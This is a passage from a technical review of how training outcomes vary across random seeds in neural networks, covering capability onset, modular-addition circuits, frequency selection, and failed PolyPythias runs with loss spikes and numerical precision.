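
"Suddenly" here means between one checkpoint and the next. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, a fairly steady improvement over several hundred steps would look like a jump. The recorded onset can also be off by up to 500 steps. This error matters little when seeds differ by tens of thousands of steps, but it rules out close comparisons between early onsets.

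A bigger problem is the use of a single prompt. Baherwani and colleagues found that onset varies between prompts that test the same task, and gave this as a reason for studying one prompt at a time. But with only one prompt, some of the spread between seeds may come from how each model handles that particular string rather than from when it learns the task. Separating the two would require measuring onset for many prompts in every seed and checking whether a seed that is late on one prompt is also late on the others.

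Evidence from inside the models suggests that the prompts do draw on a common skill. For each 410-million-parameter seed, the researchers identified the 16 attention heads that mattered most for each copying prompt. On average, 23% of the heads identified were common to all the prompts, compared with about 5% expected by chance. However, the overlap varied widely between seeds, with 46% in one and only 7% in another.

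### Moving an attention pattern back in time

Baherwani and colleagues found those heads with an experiment called patching, which also tests what changes when a capability appears. The steps are:

1. Take the first checkpoint that solves the prompt and the last one that doesn't.
2. Run the prompt through the later checkpoint and record where each head directs its attention.
3. Run the prompt through the earlier checkpoint, but force one head to use the later attention pattern. Leave everything else unchanged.
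4. Measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.
5. Repeat for every head, then patch the 16 most effective heads together.

Patching these heads recovered most of the difference between the two checkpoints. In the copying task, one head had learned to attend to the previous token and another to the token to be copied. Both had spread their attention almost evenly before the onset.

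This is strong evidence that, just before the capability appeared, the model lacked only the right attention patterns. It is weaker evidence about the whole run, because the rest of the network had little time to change between the two checkpoints. Patching the same patterns into a checkpoint from 20,000 steps earlier would show whether the other parts were already able to support the capability at that point. The experiment also doesn't explain why the pattern forms so much later with one seed than with another.

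### A task in which the order is arbitrary

To look for a possible reason, the researchers used an artificial task with a known solution. The model receives a string x of 16 random bits and must produce 16 new ones. Each new bit is 1 if an odd number of three particular input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Each row of a matrix A marks the three input bits that determine one new bit, so the correct output is Ax mod 2. To solve a row, the model has to find the right three bits to attend to.

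The loss of a one-layer transformer stays flat for long periods and then drops abruptly as the model learns a row. During one drop, two heads together went from nearly uniform attention to the correct pattern within 500 steps. Different seeds learned the rows in different orders and at different times.

That isn't surprising, because every row has the same number of relevant bits and matters equally to the loss, so there is little reason for one to be learned before another. In ordinary text, some skills are needed more often than others. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) proposed in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* that a smooth loss curve hides abrupt gains, each from learning a separate skill, and that language models learn the most frequently needed skills first. Baherwani and colleagues regard their results as support for this model. If the model is right, chance should mostly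 reorder skills of similar frequency. That would fit the rank correlation of 0.81 that Liu and colleagues found between the orders in which different language models learn tasks.

The artificial task also suggests that learning an attention pattern resembles a search. There are 560 ways to choose three bits out of 16 and 12,870 ways to choose eight. With eight relevant bits per row, the model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps. When the researchers nudged its attention towards the correct bits, it solved the task in under 1,000 steps.

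If each head learns independently, a model with more heads is more likely to learn the pattern. If each head had a 5% chance of learning it during training, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.95ᴴ for H heads, which is 34% for eight heads and 81% for 32. This would produce the kind of gradual rise in success rate that Zhao and colleagues describe. The calculation is simplified, since the heads train together and some patterns need two of them, but adding heads did consistently improve learning in the artificial task.

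### Attention patterns that arrive on schedule

Some attention patterns emerge at predictable points in training. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) trained models with six combinations of batch size and text length, using three seeds for each. The onset of induction heads varied little between seeds, and a formula based on batch size and text length predicted it well. However, if one run in ten were very late, three seeds would include no late run 73% of the time.

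Trott used more seeds and found similar regularity in previous-token heads. A single curve fitted to all his runs accounted for 95% of the variation in how strongly the best such head attended to the previous token.

Zucchet, d'Angelo and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The emergence of sparse attention*, that the time at which small transformers learn to focus on a few relevant tokens follows power laws and depends on the structure of the task, the architecture and the training algorithm. The average onset can be predictable in this way even if individual runs vary around it. This variation seems to be small for simple patterns that are useful almost everywhere in text, and larger for patterns that are rarely useful or hard to discover.

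### Why averages look steady when single skills do not

Working from the same checkpoints, Van der Wal and colleagues (*PolyPythias*) call training "highly consistent" across seeds, and Baherwani and colleagues (*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*) describe capabilities as arising randomly. The papers share an author, Naomi Saphra. The two descriptions are compatible because an average over many questions can be stable even when the answer to each one depends on chance.

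Let εᵢ be the share of runs that get question i wrong. If errors on different questions are independent, the variance of a run's accuracy on n questions is

variance = (1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

If half the runs get each question on a 1,000-question test right, independently of the other questions, the standard deviation of scores across runs is only 1.6 percentage points. Nearly every run would score between 47% and 53%, even though no one could predict which questions it would get right.

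*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) found almost exactly this in image classifiers. Jordan trained the same network 60,000 times. One test image was classified correctly by 36% of the runs and another by 61%. If the two outcomes were independent, 22.0% of runs should have got both right, and 21.8% did. The formula predicted a standard deviation of 0.145 percentage points in overall accuracy, and the measured value was 0.149.

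The calculation fails when many questions depend on the same skill, because a run that lacks the skill gets all of them wrong. If all 1,000 questions depended on one ability that half the runs acquired, accuracy would split into two clusters, and its standard deviation across runs would be about 50 points. The MMLU experiment is probably a milder case, since a model that can't answer in the right format loses marks on every subject. Jordan also found that runs differ more in overall quality when the test data come from a different distribution than the training data, as they do by design in the addition and grammar tests.

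The steady averages in PolyPythias therefore suggest that, outside the two outlier runs, no single skill that arrives by chance determines the scores on those benchmarks. But we can't tell from these averages whether a particular run has learned to copy a string of numbers.

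## The case that only the general form of the solution is fixed

Two training runs may produce networks that solve the same task in different ways. This is hard to check in a language model because nobody can write down the full calculation behind most of its answers. Small networks trained on arithmetic are easier to study because researchers can read much of the algorithm from the weights and compare it between runs.

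Chughtai and colleagues used such networks to test whether similar runs learn the same circuits (strong universality) or only circuits from the same family (weak universality). If two seeds produce different circuits, the strong claim is false. The weak claim is harder to refute, because almost any result fits it if researchers define the family loosely enough.

### Adding on a circle

The standard test task is modular addition. The network receives two numbers a and b between 0 and p − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 7, for example, 5 + 4 gives 2. The numbers are encoded as arbitrary symbols, so the network has to learn from examples how they relate to each other.

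Trained networks usually place the numbers on circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number t sits at the point (cos(2πkt/p), sin(2πkt/p)), and adding a number means rotating by its angle. With p = 7 and k = 1, neighbouring numbers are 51.4° apart. The number 5 is at 257.1° and 4 is at 205.7°. Their angles add up to 462.9°, which is one full turn plus 102.9°, the position of 2. The network then gives each possible answer c a score of

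score(c) = cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p),

which reaches its peak of 1 at the correct answer.

Other frequencies work too. With k = 2, each number is 102.9° from the next, so the order around the circle is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. There are (p − 1)/2 different circles when p is odd, because the remaining frequencies only give mirror images. These are the scores for 5 + 4 on all three circles for p = 7:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Sum |
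|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.0 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

The correct answer scores highest on every circle, but its lead on a single circle can be tiny. With p = 59, the best wrong answer scores 0.994, against 1 for the correct answer. Adding circles widens the lead, because a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another. *Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) confirmed this by removing circles from trained networks. With one circle left, a network could not do the task. With two, its loss was still high, and with three it was close to zero.

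Their networks typically ended up with three to five circles. For p = 59, there are 29 circles to choose from, which gives 3,654 possible sets of three and 118,755 sets of five. Two networks can therefore use the same method without having any circles in common.

The circles themselves appear in study after study. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes them as a robust regularity. It also reports that the last layer usually becomes visibly organized before the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the inputs, settle into their final shape.

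### Fifty networks that combine permutations

Chughtai and colleagues extended the method from addition to any finite group. A group is a set of elements with a rule for combining any two into a third, in which every element has another that undoes it. Their main example was S5, the group of all 120 ways to reorder five objects. Combining two elements of S5 means doing one reordering after the other.

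The extension relies on representations. In this mathematical sense, a representation ρ assigns a matrix to every element, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The algorithm has three steps:

1. Turn the inputs a and b into the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them, which gives ρ(ab).
3. For each possible answer c, multiply the result by ρ(c⁻¹), the matrix that undoes c, and add up the numbers on the diagonal. This sum is largest when c = ab, because everything then cancels out and leaves the identity matrix.

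In modular addition, the matrices are rotations, and the sum in step 3 is 2cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), which is twice the score above. So each frequency is one representation.

Every group has a fixed list of representations that can't be broken down further. S5 has six, apart from a trivial one. The "sign" representation is a single number, +1 or −1, depending on whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps. It can only narrow 120 possible answers to 60. The "standard" representation uses 4 × 4 matrices and is enough to identify the answer. The other four have dimensions 4, 5, 5 and 6.

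Chughtai and colleagues first analyzed one network in detail. The sign and standard representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in its outputs, and the loss fell by 70% when they kept only that part. Removing the standard representation from the hidden layer raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than the 4.79 expected from random guessing.

They then trained the same network from 50 seeds. Most ended with two representations, usually sign and standard. Some had more, and some included the other four-dimensional representation or one of the five-dimensional ones. This rules out strong universality for the task. To test the weak claim, they trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found the same three-step algorithm every time.

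The results are more regular than the paper's abstract suggests. It calls the choice of circuits and the order in which they develop arbitrary, but the sign representation consistently came first, and none of the 50 runs learned the six-dimensional one, though its true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The choice is better described as random, with some representations more likely than others. Simplicity alone doesn't explain which are more likely, since the networks learned the standard representation more often than the other four-dimensional one, even though the latter performs better for the same total size of weights.

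### Cosets instead of matrices

Stander and colleagues later studied networks trained on permutations under identical conditions and concluded that the networks don't multiply matrices. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, report that Stander and colleagues found circuits based on cosets, and treat this as refuting the claim that the matrix algorithm is universal.

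A coset is a set of elements that share a certain property. For instance, the 24 reorderings of five objects that move the first object to third place form a coset in S5. A network could work out which of several such sets contain the answer, then pick the one reordering that belongs to all of them, which it can do once it knows where four of the five objects go.

The two accounts are hard to tell apart by looking at a network's outputs. We can write a reordering of five objects as a 5 × 5 grid, with a 1 for each object and the place it moves to, and 0s everywhere else. These grids form a representation, which breaks down into the standard representation plus a trivial part. But each entry in the grid also shows whether the reordering belongs to a particular coset. Both accounts therefore predict outputs built from the standard representation.

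The difference lies in step 2, where the evidence for matrix multiplication is weaker. Chughtai and colleagues could recover the product matrices almost exactly from the hidden layer, which shows that the layer contains this information but not how the neurons computed it. In the neurons devoted to the standard representation, terms that depend on the product explained only 11% of the variation, compared with 77% for terms that depend on a or b alone. Removing the terms in a or b alone did not hurt performance, so the network relies on the product terms. The dispute is over how ordinary neurons, which can't multiply directly, produce them.

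### The clock and the pizza

Even in modular addition, networks can compute the answer from the circle in more than one way. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) compared two small transformers trained on addition modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had constant attention, which always gives both inputs the same weight.

The ordinary transformer used the "clock" algorithm, which Nanda and colleagues had already found. This algorithm adds the two angles using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. That requires multiplying the coordinates of one number by those of the other, which attention can do.

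The constant-attention transformer used what Zhong and colleagues call the "pizza" algorithm, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. For p = 7, the midpoint of 5 and 4 lies in the direction 231.4°, half the sum of their angles (462.9°). The pairs 3 + 6, 0 + 2 and 1 + 1 also give 2 modulo 7, and all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle. Each answer has its own line, and the areas around these lines look like slices of a pizza. Doubling the midpoint's angle gives the direction of the answer. This step requires absolute values, which ordinary neurons compute easily, rather than multiplication. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) notes that the pizza's first step is linear in the embeddings, unlike the clock's.

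The pizza algorithm has a weakness, which shows in its scores:

score(c) = |cos(πk(a − b)/p)| × cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The second factor is the clock's score, and the first is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This distance shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. It is 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, so the correct answer's lead over the next best falls from 0.34 to 0.08. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, as are 2 and 8. Both midpoints fall on the centre, so every answer gets the same score. Using several circles can make up for this, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another.

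Zhong and colleagues used two measures to tell the algorithms apart. Gradient symmetricity compares how an output responds to small changes in each of the two embeddings. It is close to 100% for the pizza, which adds the embeddings. Distance irrelevance is the typical spread of correct-answer scores among pairs with the same difference a − b, divided by the spread among all pairs. This ratio is typically below 0.4 for the pizza, whose scores depend on that difference, and higher for the clock.

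| Measurement | Ordinary attention (clock) | Constant attention (pizza) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 33% | 99% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Accuracy with only three circles left | 100% | 91.4% |

When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its outputs and the clock formula 75%. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they listed the outputs for every possible input to confirm that the network doubles the angle, but did not work out how its neurons do this.

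Between these two extremes, the algorithm switched abruptly as Zhong and colleagues varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. They report that different initial weights can also lead to a different algorithm, and that many networks run several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel. Some solutions used no circle. Weak universality can accommodate these results only if its family of solutions includes more than one algorithm.

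### One algorithm or two

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, the pizza and the coset circuits are all versions of one algorithm based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, if a number between 0 and 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. The first remainder allows 3, 10, 17 and so on, the second allows 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

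Each clue picks out a coset. A prime number like 59 has no smaller factors to provide such clues, but McCracken and colleagues found that neurons use approximate cosets. Each neuron responds to a group of answers that lie near each other on the circle of its frequency. Neurons with other frequencies respond to different groups, and the correct answer is the one that is in all of these groups.

An account this general could fit almost anything, so it matters whether it predicts something new. It predicts that the number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and the number did grow this way in clocks, pizzas and simpler networks. When p was 66, which is not prime, all the architectures favoured frequencies that give exact cosets. The researchers could also replace first-layer neurons with simple waves without losing accuracy. However, deeper layers of transformers needed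 a second kind of wave, and it is still a conjecture that the account covers all groups.

The disagreement over clocks and pizzas is therefore mostly about the level of description. McCracken and colleagues accept that the circuits differ, and compare them to two programs that carry out the same search with different data structures. The better level depends on the question. The abstract algorithm is enough to predict how many frequencies a network will need for a larger p, but predicting which sums the network is most likely to get wrong requires knowing whether it is a clock or a pizza. The dispute over matrices and cosets differs because it includes a factual question about what the neurons compute.

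### Which frequencies survive

A network's random initial embeddings contain a little of every frequency, and most of these frequencies fade during training. To test whether the initial embeddings determine which frequencies survive, Ding and colleagues took ten sets of embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the other initial weights and the data. Frequencies that were stronger at the start survived more often (correlation 0.85).

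They then changed the initial strength of one frequency and left the others alone. The frequency survived almost every time when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they made it much weaker. This is good evidence that initial strength affects whether a frequency survives, rather than merely correlating with it.

Frequencies that shrank less in the first few steps were also more likely to survive. A simple classifier predicted survival from initial strength and early change with 83.8% accuracy. But if five of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that all of them will fade is already 83% accurate, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless the sample contained similar numbers of surviving and fading frequencies.

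In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied competition between frequencies within each neuron rather than across the whole network. They trained two-layer networks in which each number has its own input unit, and every neuron ended up with one frequency. For a simplified type of neuron, they proved that the winner is the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned between the neuron's input and output weights. It grows exponentially faster than the others, so a small initial lead decides the outcome. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random initial weights already contain the winning frequency.

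In June 2026, He, Wang and colleagues extended their analysis to all finite groups in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*. They proved that each neuron almost surely ends up with a single representation, along with its mirror image. For some groups, they also proved that a neuron is equally likely to end up with any of the non-trivial representations. This is because the initial weights are equally likely to point in any direction, which gives each of these representations the same chance of starting out largest.

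The proof of equal chances covers only groups in which the order of combination doesn't matter and no non-trivial representation is its own mirror image, such as addition modulo an odd p. It doesn't cover permutations. In other groups, representations with more dimensions start out larger, and they won more often when the researchers trained networks on permutations of four objects.

A network can be predictable even if the frequency of each neuron is random. The February study used 512 neurons and p = 23, which gives 11 frequencies. With random assignment, each frequency would have about 47 neurons on average, and the probability that a given frequency had none would be (10/11)⁵¹², or less than one in 10²¹. Networks from different seeds would each contain all 11 frequencies, as the trained network did, but in different neurons. With 30 neurons, a given frequency would be missing about 6%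 of the time.

The training setup determines how much seeds can differ. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and separate input units learn every frequency, while those with trainable embeddings or extra layers learn only a handful. They don't know why. Which frequencies a network learns therefore matters much only when it learns a handful.

The theory does not yet explain the results for S5. Its six-dimensional representation should have the largest starting size, but none of the 50 runs learned it. Those networks differed from the ones in the proof in several ways, including their use of weight decay, which steadily shrinks all the weights, and their training on only part of the table of combinations. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) lists as an open problem how to find the probability that a network learns each set of representations, given the group, width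 and strength of weight decay.

### What the learning rule changes

Like the seed, the learning rule influences a circuit's final form. A learning rule is the way a network computes its learning signals and turns them into weight changes. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) compared several of these rules. Every rule that led to grokking produced the same algorithm based on circles, and none produced the pizza algorithm, but the number of neurons that carried out the algorithm varied with the rule.

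To measure this, they took the size aⱼ of each neuron's outgoing weights and calculated an effective number of neurons:

effective number = (Σ aⱼ)² / Σ aⱼ².

If half of 256 neurons had equal outgoing weights and the rest had none, the effective number of neurons would be 128. With a standard learning rule, a layer of 256 had an effective number of about 154. The researchers then rescaled the learning signals so that they were equally strong for every neuron in the layer. The effective number rose to 254 and varied little between seeds, while accuracy on unseen sums fell from 99.8% to 97.6%.

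The proposed explanation is that a neuron stays in use only if its learning signal is strong enough to offset weight decay or similar effects. Changing the rule had the same result in a network that had already grokked. Within 300 passes through the training data, the computation spread across nearly the whole layer, and accuracy stayed above 98%.

The rule can also determine whether a network generalizes at all. With several rules, including one that keeps only the direction of each weight's learning signal, networks fitted the training data but stayed near zero accuracy on unseen sums for 15,000 passes.

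Networks that share an algorithm can still learn a new task at different speeds. When Sager and colleagues retrained the addition networks on subtraction, those with the smaller circuit reached 90% accuracy after 640 passes, and those with the larger one after 1,540. Much of the difference came from neurons the smaller circuit left unused. Removing them didn't change accuracy on addition, but it made subtraction take almost twice as long to learn.

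## Whether outlier runs are accidents or part of the normal spread

Language-model runs can go badly wrong even when only the seed differs. The view that development is repeatable depends on such runs being rare exceptions, so their frequency and causes matter.

### Two bad runs at 410 million parameters

The outliers in PolyPythias are seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model. In both runs, the loss jumped sharply partway through training and benchmark accuracy dropped suddenly. Van der Wal and colleagues saw no loss spikes in any other run.

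For each model size and each of the four informative benchmarks, they also flagged as an outlier any run whose final accuracy was more than two standard deviations from the mean of all ten seeds. This rule flagged only these two seeds.

This rule works poorly in small groups because failed runs lower the mean and inflate the standard deviation. If two of ten runs fail equally badly and the other eight score the same, the failures lie exactly two standard deviations below the mean, which is the furthest below it that two of ten runs can both be on the same benchmark. With three equal failures, each would be only about 1.5 standard deviations below, and the rule would flag none of them. The loss curves are better evidence that something went wrong.

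*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (Kishino, Takase and colleagues, 2025) compared the probabilities that models assign to 10,000 texts. It excluded the same two seeds, 3 and 4, because the comparison revealed their loss spikes. The seven remaining seeds ended about 0.1 bits per byte apart, compared with 0.15 to 1.7 for models of different sizes.

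Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, found that seed 3 is also abnormal in how its training data influenced it. They measured the influence of a batch by how much closer it moved the weights to their final values:

influence = ‖θ* − θₜ‖² − ‖θ* − θₜ₊₁‖²,

where θₜ stands for the weights before the update, θₜ₊₁ for the weights after it and θ* for the weights at the end of the run. They then estimated each text's share. In seeds 0 and 1, technical texts were common among the least helpful examples early in training and became less so later. Seed 3 followed a different pattern, which Nishida and colleagues put down to the failure of the run. They did not test seed 4.

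This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the measure compares every step with the run's own final weights, so a failure late in training changes the scores of texts the model trained on much earlier. In a 1.4-billion-parameter run that did not fail, using the weights from step 30,000 instead of the final weights reversed much of the ranking of texts (the correlation with the original ranking was −0.55). Seed 3's final weights are clearly unusual, but its data may have had a normal influence until the run failed.

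### Training maps

Van der Wal and colleagues tried to describe these failures in terms of the models' weights, using a method from *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023). They summarized each checkpoint with 14 statistics, such as the average size and variance of the weights. They then used a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a run moves between a few unobserved states, to assign each checkpoint to one of five states. The resulting sequence of states is the run's training map.

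Most runs passed through the five states in order, without going back. The table gives the average step at which each transition occurred, in thousands, with the standard deviation across seeds. The figures for the 410-million-parameter model exclude seeds 3 and 4.

| Model size | State 0 to 1 | State 1 to 2 | State 2 to 3 | State 3 to 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 5 ± 0.7 | 38 ± 3.5 | 72 ± 2.2 | 108 ± 2.7 |
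| 31M | 7 ± 0.7 | 42 ± 2.6 | 69 ± 2.1 | 104 ± 2.0 |
| 70M | 6 ± 0.6 | 28 ± 3.1 | 58 ± 3.3 | 94 ± 2.5 |
| 160M | 2 ± 0 | 18 ± 0.8 | 61 ± 1.5 | 100 ± 1.6 |
| 410M | 18 ± 22.6 | 35 ± 24.1 | 73 ± 20.9 | 114 ± 4.9 |

In models of up to 160 million parameters, the timing of the transitions varies little across seeds. But the transitions may not mark real stages of development. Any run that passes through five states in order has four transitions, whatever happens during training. In the 14-million-parameter model, they come 33,000 to 36,000 steps apart, as they would if the method were dividing a slow, steady drift into equal parts. Each model size also has its own hidden Markov model, so state 2 at one size may not correspond to state 2 at another.

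Only the maps of seeds 3 and 4 contain "forks", which are returns to an earlier state. Both runs entered state 2 early but never moved from it to state 3. In the stable runs, a drop in the weights' overall size and variance and in the median bias (biases are constants that a layer adds to its outputs) led from state 2 to state 3.

These runs went to state 4 instead, driven by changes in their singular values, which measure how strongly a weight matrix amplifies inputs in different directions. The largest singular value and the variance of the singular values both rose. The variance then fell sharply as the runs returned to earlier states, and their performance dropped at the same time. We can't tell from the maps whether these changes caused the failures or were symptoms of them.

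### Whether the maps predict failure

To test whether a map predicts performance, van der Wal and colleagues counted how many checkpoints each run spent in each state. They used linear regression to predict each run's final accuracy, standardized and averaged over the four benchmarks, from these counts. At 410 million parameters, the regression explained 99% of the variance in accuracy between seeds.

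With only ten runs, a regression can reach a high R² by chance. The five counts always add up to 154, so they provide only four independent predictors. Four predictors unrelated to the outcome would give an R² of 4/9, or 0.44, on average. At the other four sizes, R² was 0.75, 0.64, 0.41 and 0.03, which averages 0.46, close to the level expected by chance.

Most of the variance at 410 million parameters comes from a single run, seed 4. The paper lists a value of −2.80 for that seed, −0.57 for seed 3 and between 0.29 and 0.49 for each of the other eight. It calls these values regression coefficients, but a regression on state counts has one coefficient per state. The values add up to zero, and their mean square divided by the variance of the real scores gives R², to within rounding. Fitted scores have both properties, so the values are almost certainly the accuracies that the regression predicted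 for each seed.

Seed 4 accounts for 82% of the sum of squares. Any measurement that only separated seeds 3 and 4 from each other and from the rest would reach an R² of about 0.98. The regression therefore shows little more than that two failed runs have unusual maps.

Hidden Markov models fitted to networks with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters gave similar results when applied to the 410-million-parameter runs, with an R² of 0.96 or 0.97. The model fitted to 14-million-parameter networks gave an R² of only 0.18. So the outliers' weights look abnormal even compared with those of smaller networks. But the regression still used the final scores of the same ten runs, and it was not tested on any new runs.

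The maps are also of little use as an early warning. Van der Wal and colleagues needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps (84%) to make a reliable forecast. The outliers departed from the usual path long before their scores fell, but an early transition would hardly have stood out at the time, because its timing varies by more than 20,000 steps even among healthy seeds of this size.

A simpler warning sign works no better in much larger models. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on models with up to 375 billion parameters, examined the gradient norm, which measures how steeply the loss changes with the weights. In the largest model, a spike was more likely only within ten steps of a preceding high norm, so the high norm may already be part of the spike.

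### How often runs fail

An exact 95% interval for k failures in n runs contains the failure rates compatible with that result. If the true rate were at the lower limit, the probability of k or more failures would be 2.5%, and if it were at the upper limit, the probability of k or fewer would be 2.5%.

| Runs | Failures | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyPythias, all sizes | 2 of 50 | 4% | 0.5% to 14% |
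| PolyPythias, 410M only | 2 of 10 | 20% | 2.5% to 56% |
| Oskin's GPT-2 runs | 3 of 8 | 37.5% | 9% to 76% |

The second row is only weak evidence that larger models fail more often. If all fifty runs had been equally likely to fail, both failures would have occurred at the same model size 18% of the time.

The third row comes from *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026). Oskin trained eight copies of a small GPT-2 model that differed only in initial weights and data order. Five reached a perplexity between 19.0 and 19.7. (Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better.) The other three ended at 21.6, 24.4 and 39.5. The two-standard-deviation rule would have flagged only the worst of these, and the run at 21.6 was better than the average of all eight.

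The pooled failure rate of the two studies, 5 in 58 runs or 9%, would not describe either recipe. Oskin used batches of 16 sequences and PolyPythias used 1,024, and their data and learning-rate schedules also differed. The studies also define failure differently. If both recipes had the same failure rate, at least three of the five failures would fall among Oskin's eight runs only 1.6% of the time. The PolyPythias rate of 2 in 50 is itself an average over five model sizes, whose true rates may differ.

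### The case for a numerical failure

One explanation for the outliers is numerical error. Developers do much of the calculation with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. The fp16 format can't represent anything above 65,504, while bf16 has a far wider range but fewer significant digits.

Pythia's developers trained every model size in fp16 except the 1-billion-parameter one, which they switched to bf16 because of an "irreconcilable loss spike" late in training, according to their notes reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. Van der Wal and colleagues reused the original settings, so seeds 3 and 4 presumably ran in fp16. *Ziya2* (2023), which describes a 13-billion-parameter model, also reports a late spike and attributes it to numbers too large for fp16. Training became stable after a switch to bf16, but the developers also fixed software bugs, so the switch may not fully explain the improvement.

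*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) provides more controlled evidence from runs that look healthy for most of training and then deteriorate permanently. In these runs, the model's scores for possible next tokens drift upwards together. In exact arithmetic this would be harmless, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. But bf16 represents large numbers more coarsely than small ones. It can distinguish scores of 2.0 and 2.5, but if both rise by 256, it rounds them both to 258.

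To test this explanation, they varied the precision of the last layer in a 28-million-parameter model. The lowest-precision run diverged first, a mixed-precision run diverged later, and a 32-bit run stayed stable even though its scores also grew. This is good evidence that rounding turned the drift into a failure. However, they provoked the failures with very high learning rates, and bf16 fails differently from fp16. The experiment shows that rounding can ruin a run late in training, but not that it ruined seeds 3 and 4.

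In *Investigating pretraining dynamics and stability with OLMo checkpoints*, Merrill (2024) suggested a related cause for the instability of a 7-billion-parameter model. Most of its activations shrank during training while a few grew far larger than the rest, and such extreme values are prone to rounding errors. This is a conjecture, because it is based on one run and was not tested by experiment.

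### The case for a tail

Outlier runs may instead be the worst cases of an instability that is ordinary in training. Loss spikes are common in large models. *K2-Horizon* counts a spike whenever the loss rises above its recent median by more than five times its typical fluctuation. By this definition, the training that led to the final 375-billion-parameter model had 154 spikes. Another 222 occurred in stretches of training that the developers discarded when they returned to an earlier checkpoint. Many of the spikes ended within a few steps.

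*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), a report on a 300-billion-parameter model, distinguishes narrow spikes, which do little harm, from wide ones, which can lower benchmark scores to near chance. The model's developers had difficulty eliminating spikes completely.

Whether a spike ruins a run also depends on whether anyone intervenes. During one spike in *K2-Horizon*, the loss rose from about 0.9 to 5.4 and was still too high more than 400 steps later. The developers went back about 2,500 steps, and the spike did not recur. Short rewinds didn't always work. At another point, five of six repeat attempts spiked within five steps of the same place, which makes a random hardware fault unlikely. The run got past that point only after a longer rewind. The developers returned to an earlier checkpoint 40 times in all, and the model might well have counted as a failure if they hadn't.

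Oskin's results fit either account, depending on the measure. The perplexities look like the tail of a single distribution, since the mildest failure is much closer to the successful runs than to the worst failure. But the early layers used between 98 and 107 independent directions in the successful runs and between 30 and 46 in the failures, which looks more like two separate groups.

The PolyPythias outliers are too far from the other runs to fit a bell curve. At 410 million parameters, seed 4 scores more than ten standard deviations below the mean, with both figures calculated from the eight seeds that aren't outliers. If all the runs come from a single distribution, it must have a long tail, as it would if training sometimes amplified a small disturbance into a large one.

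Zhang, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence*, show how both accounts can be partly right. They inserted random tokens into the training text of a 540-million-parameter model and trained it with 20 seeds at each noise level. A run counted as a failure if its loss stayed more than 0.5 above its previous minimum for at least 600 steps. No run failed on clean text or with 30% noise, and every run failed with 70%. Between those two noise levels, the outcome depended on the seed, much as it does for some individual skills.

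Then they added a step that normalizes the vectors an attention head compares, which keeps the attention scores from growing too large. After this change to the architecture, none of their runs failed at any noise level. Chance had determined which runs failed under the original, fragile recipe.

*Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) found a similar contrast early in training. When the network normalized activations before each block of calculations, three seeds had losses between 4.50 and 4.52. When it normalized them after each block, one seed reached 4.98 and the other two stalled near 7.67.

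Seeds 3 and 4 could be rerun in higher precision with the same initial weights and batches. If both runs then succeeded, low precision still might not be the cause, because any change in the arithmetic slightly alters a run's path, and that might be enough to avoid the spike. The experiment would also need many new seeds at both levels of precision, to show whether higher precision reduces the number of failures or only changes which seeds fail.

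## Whether stages keep their timing as models grow

Healthy runs of one model size mostly reach each early stage at about the same step. Researchers who study small models to understand large ones also need each stage to come at a predictable point in a model a hundred times bigger.

### The early claim of a fixed schedule

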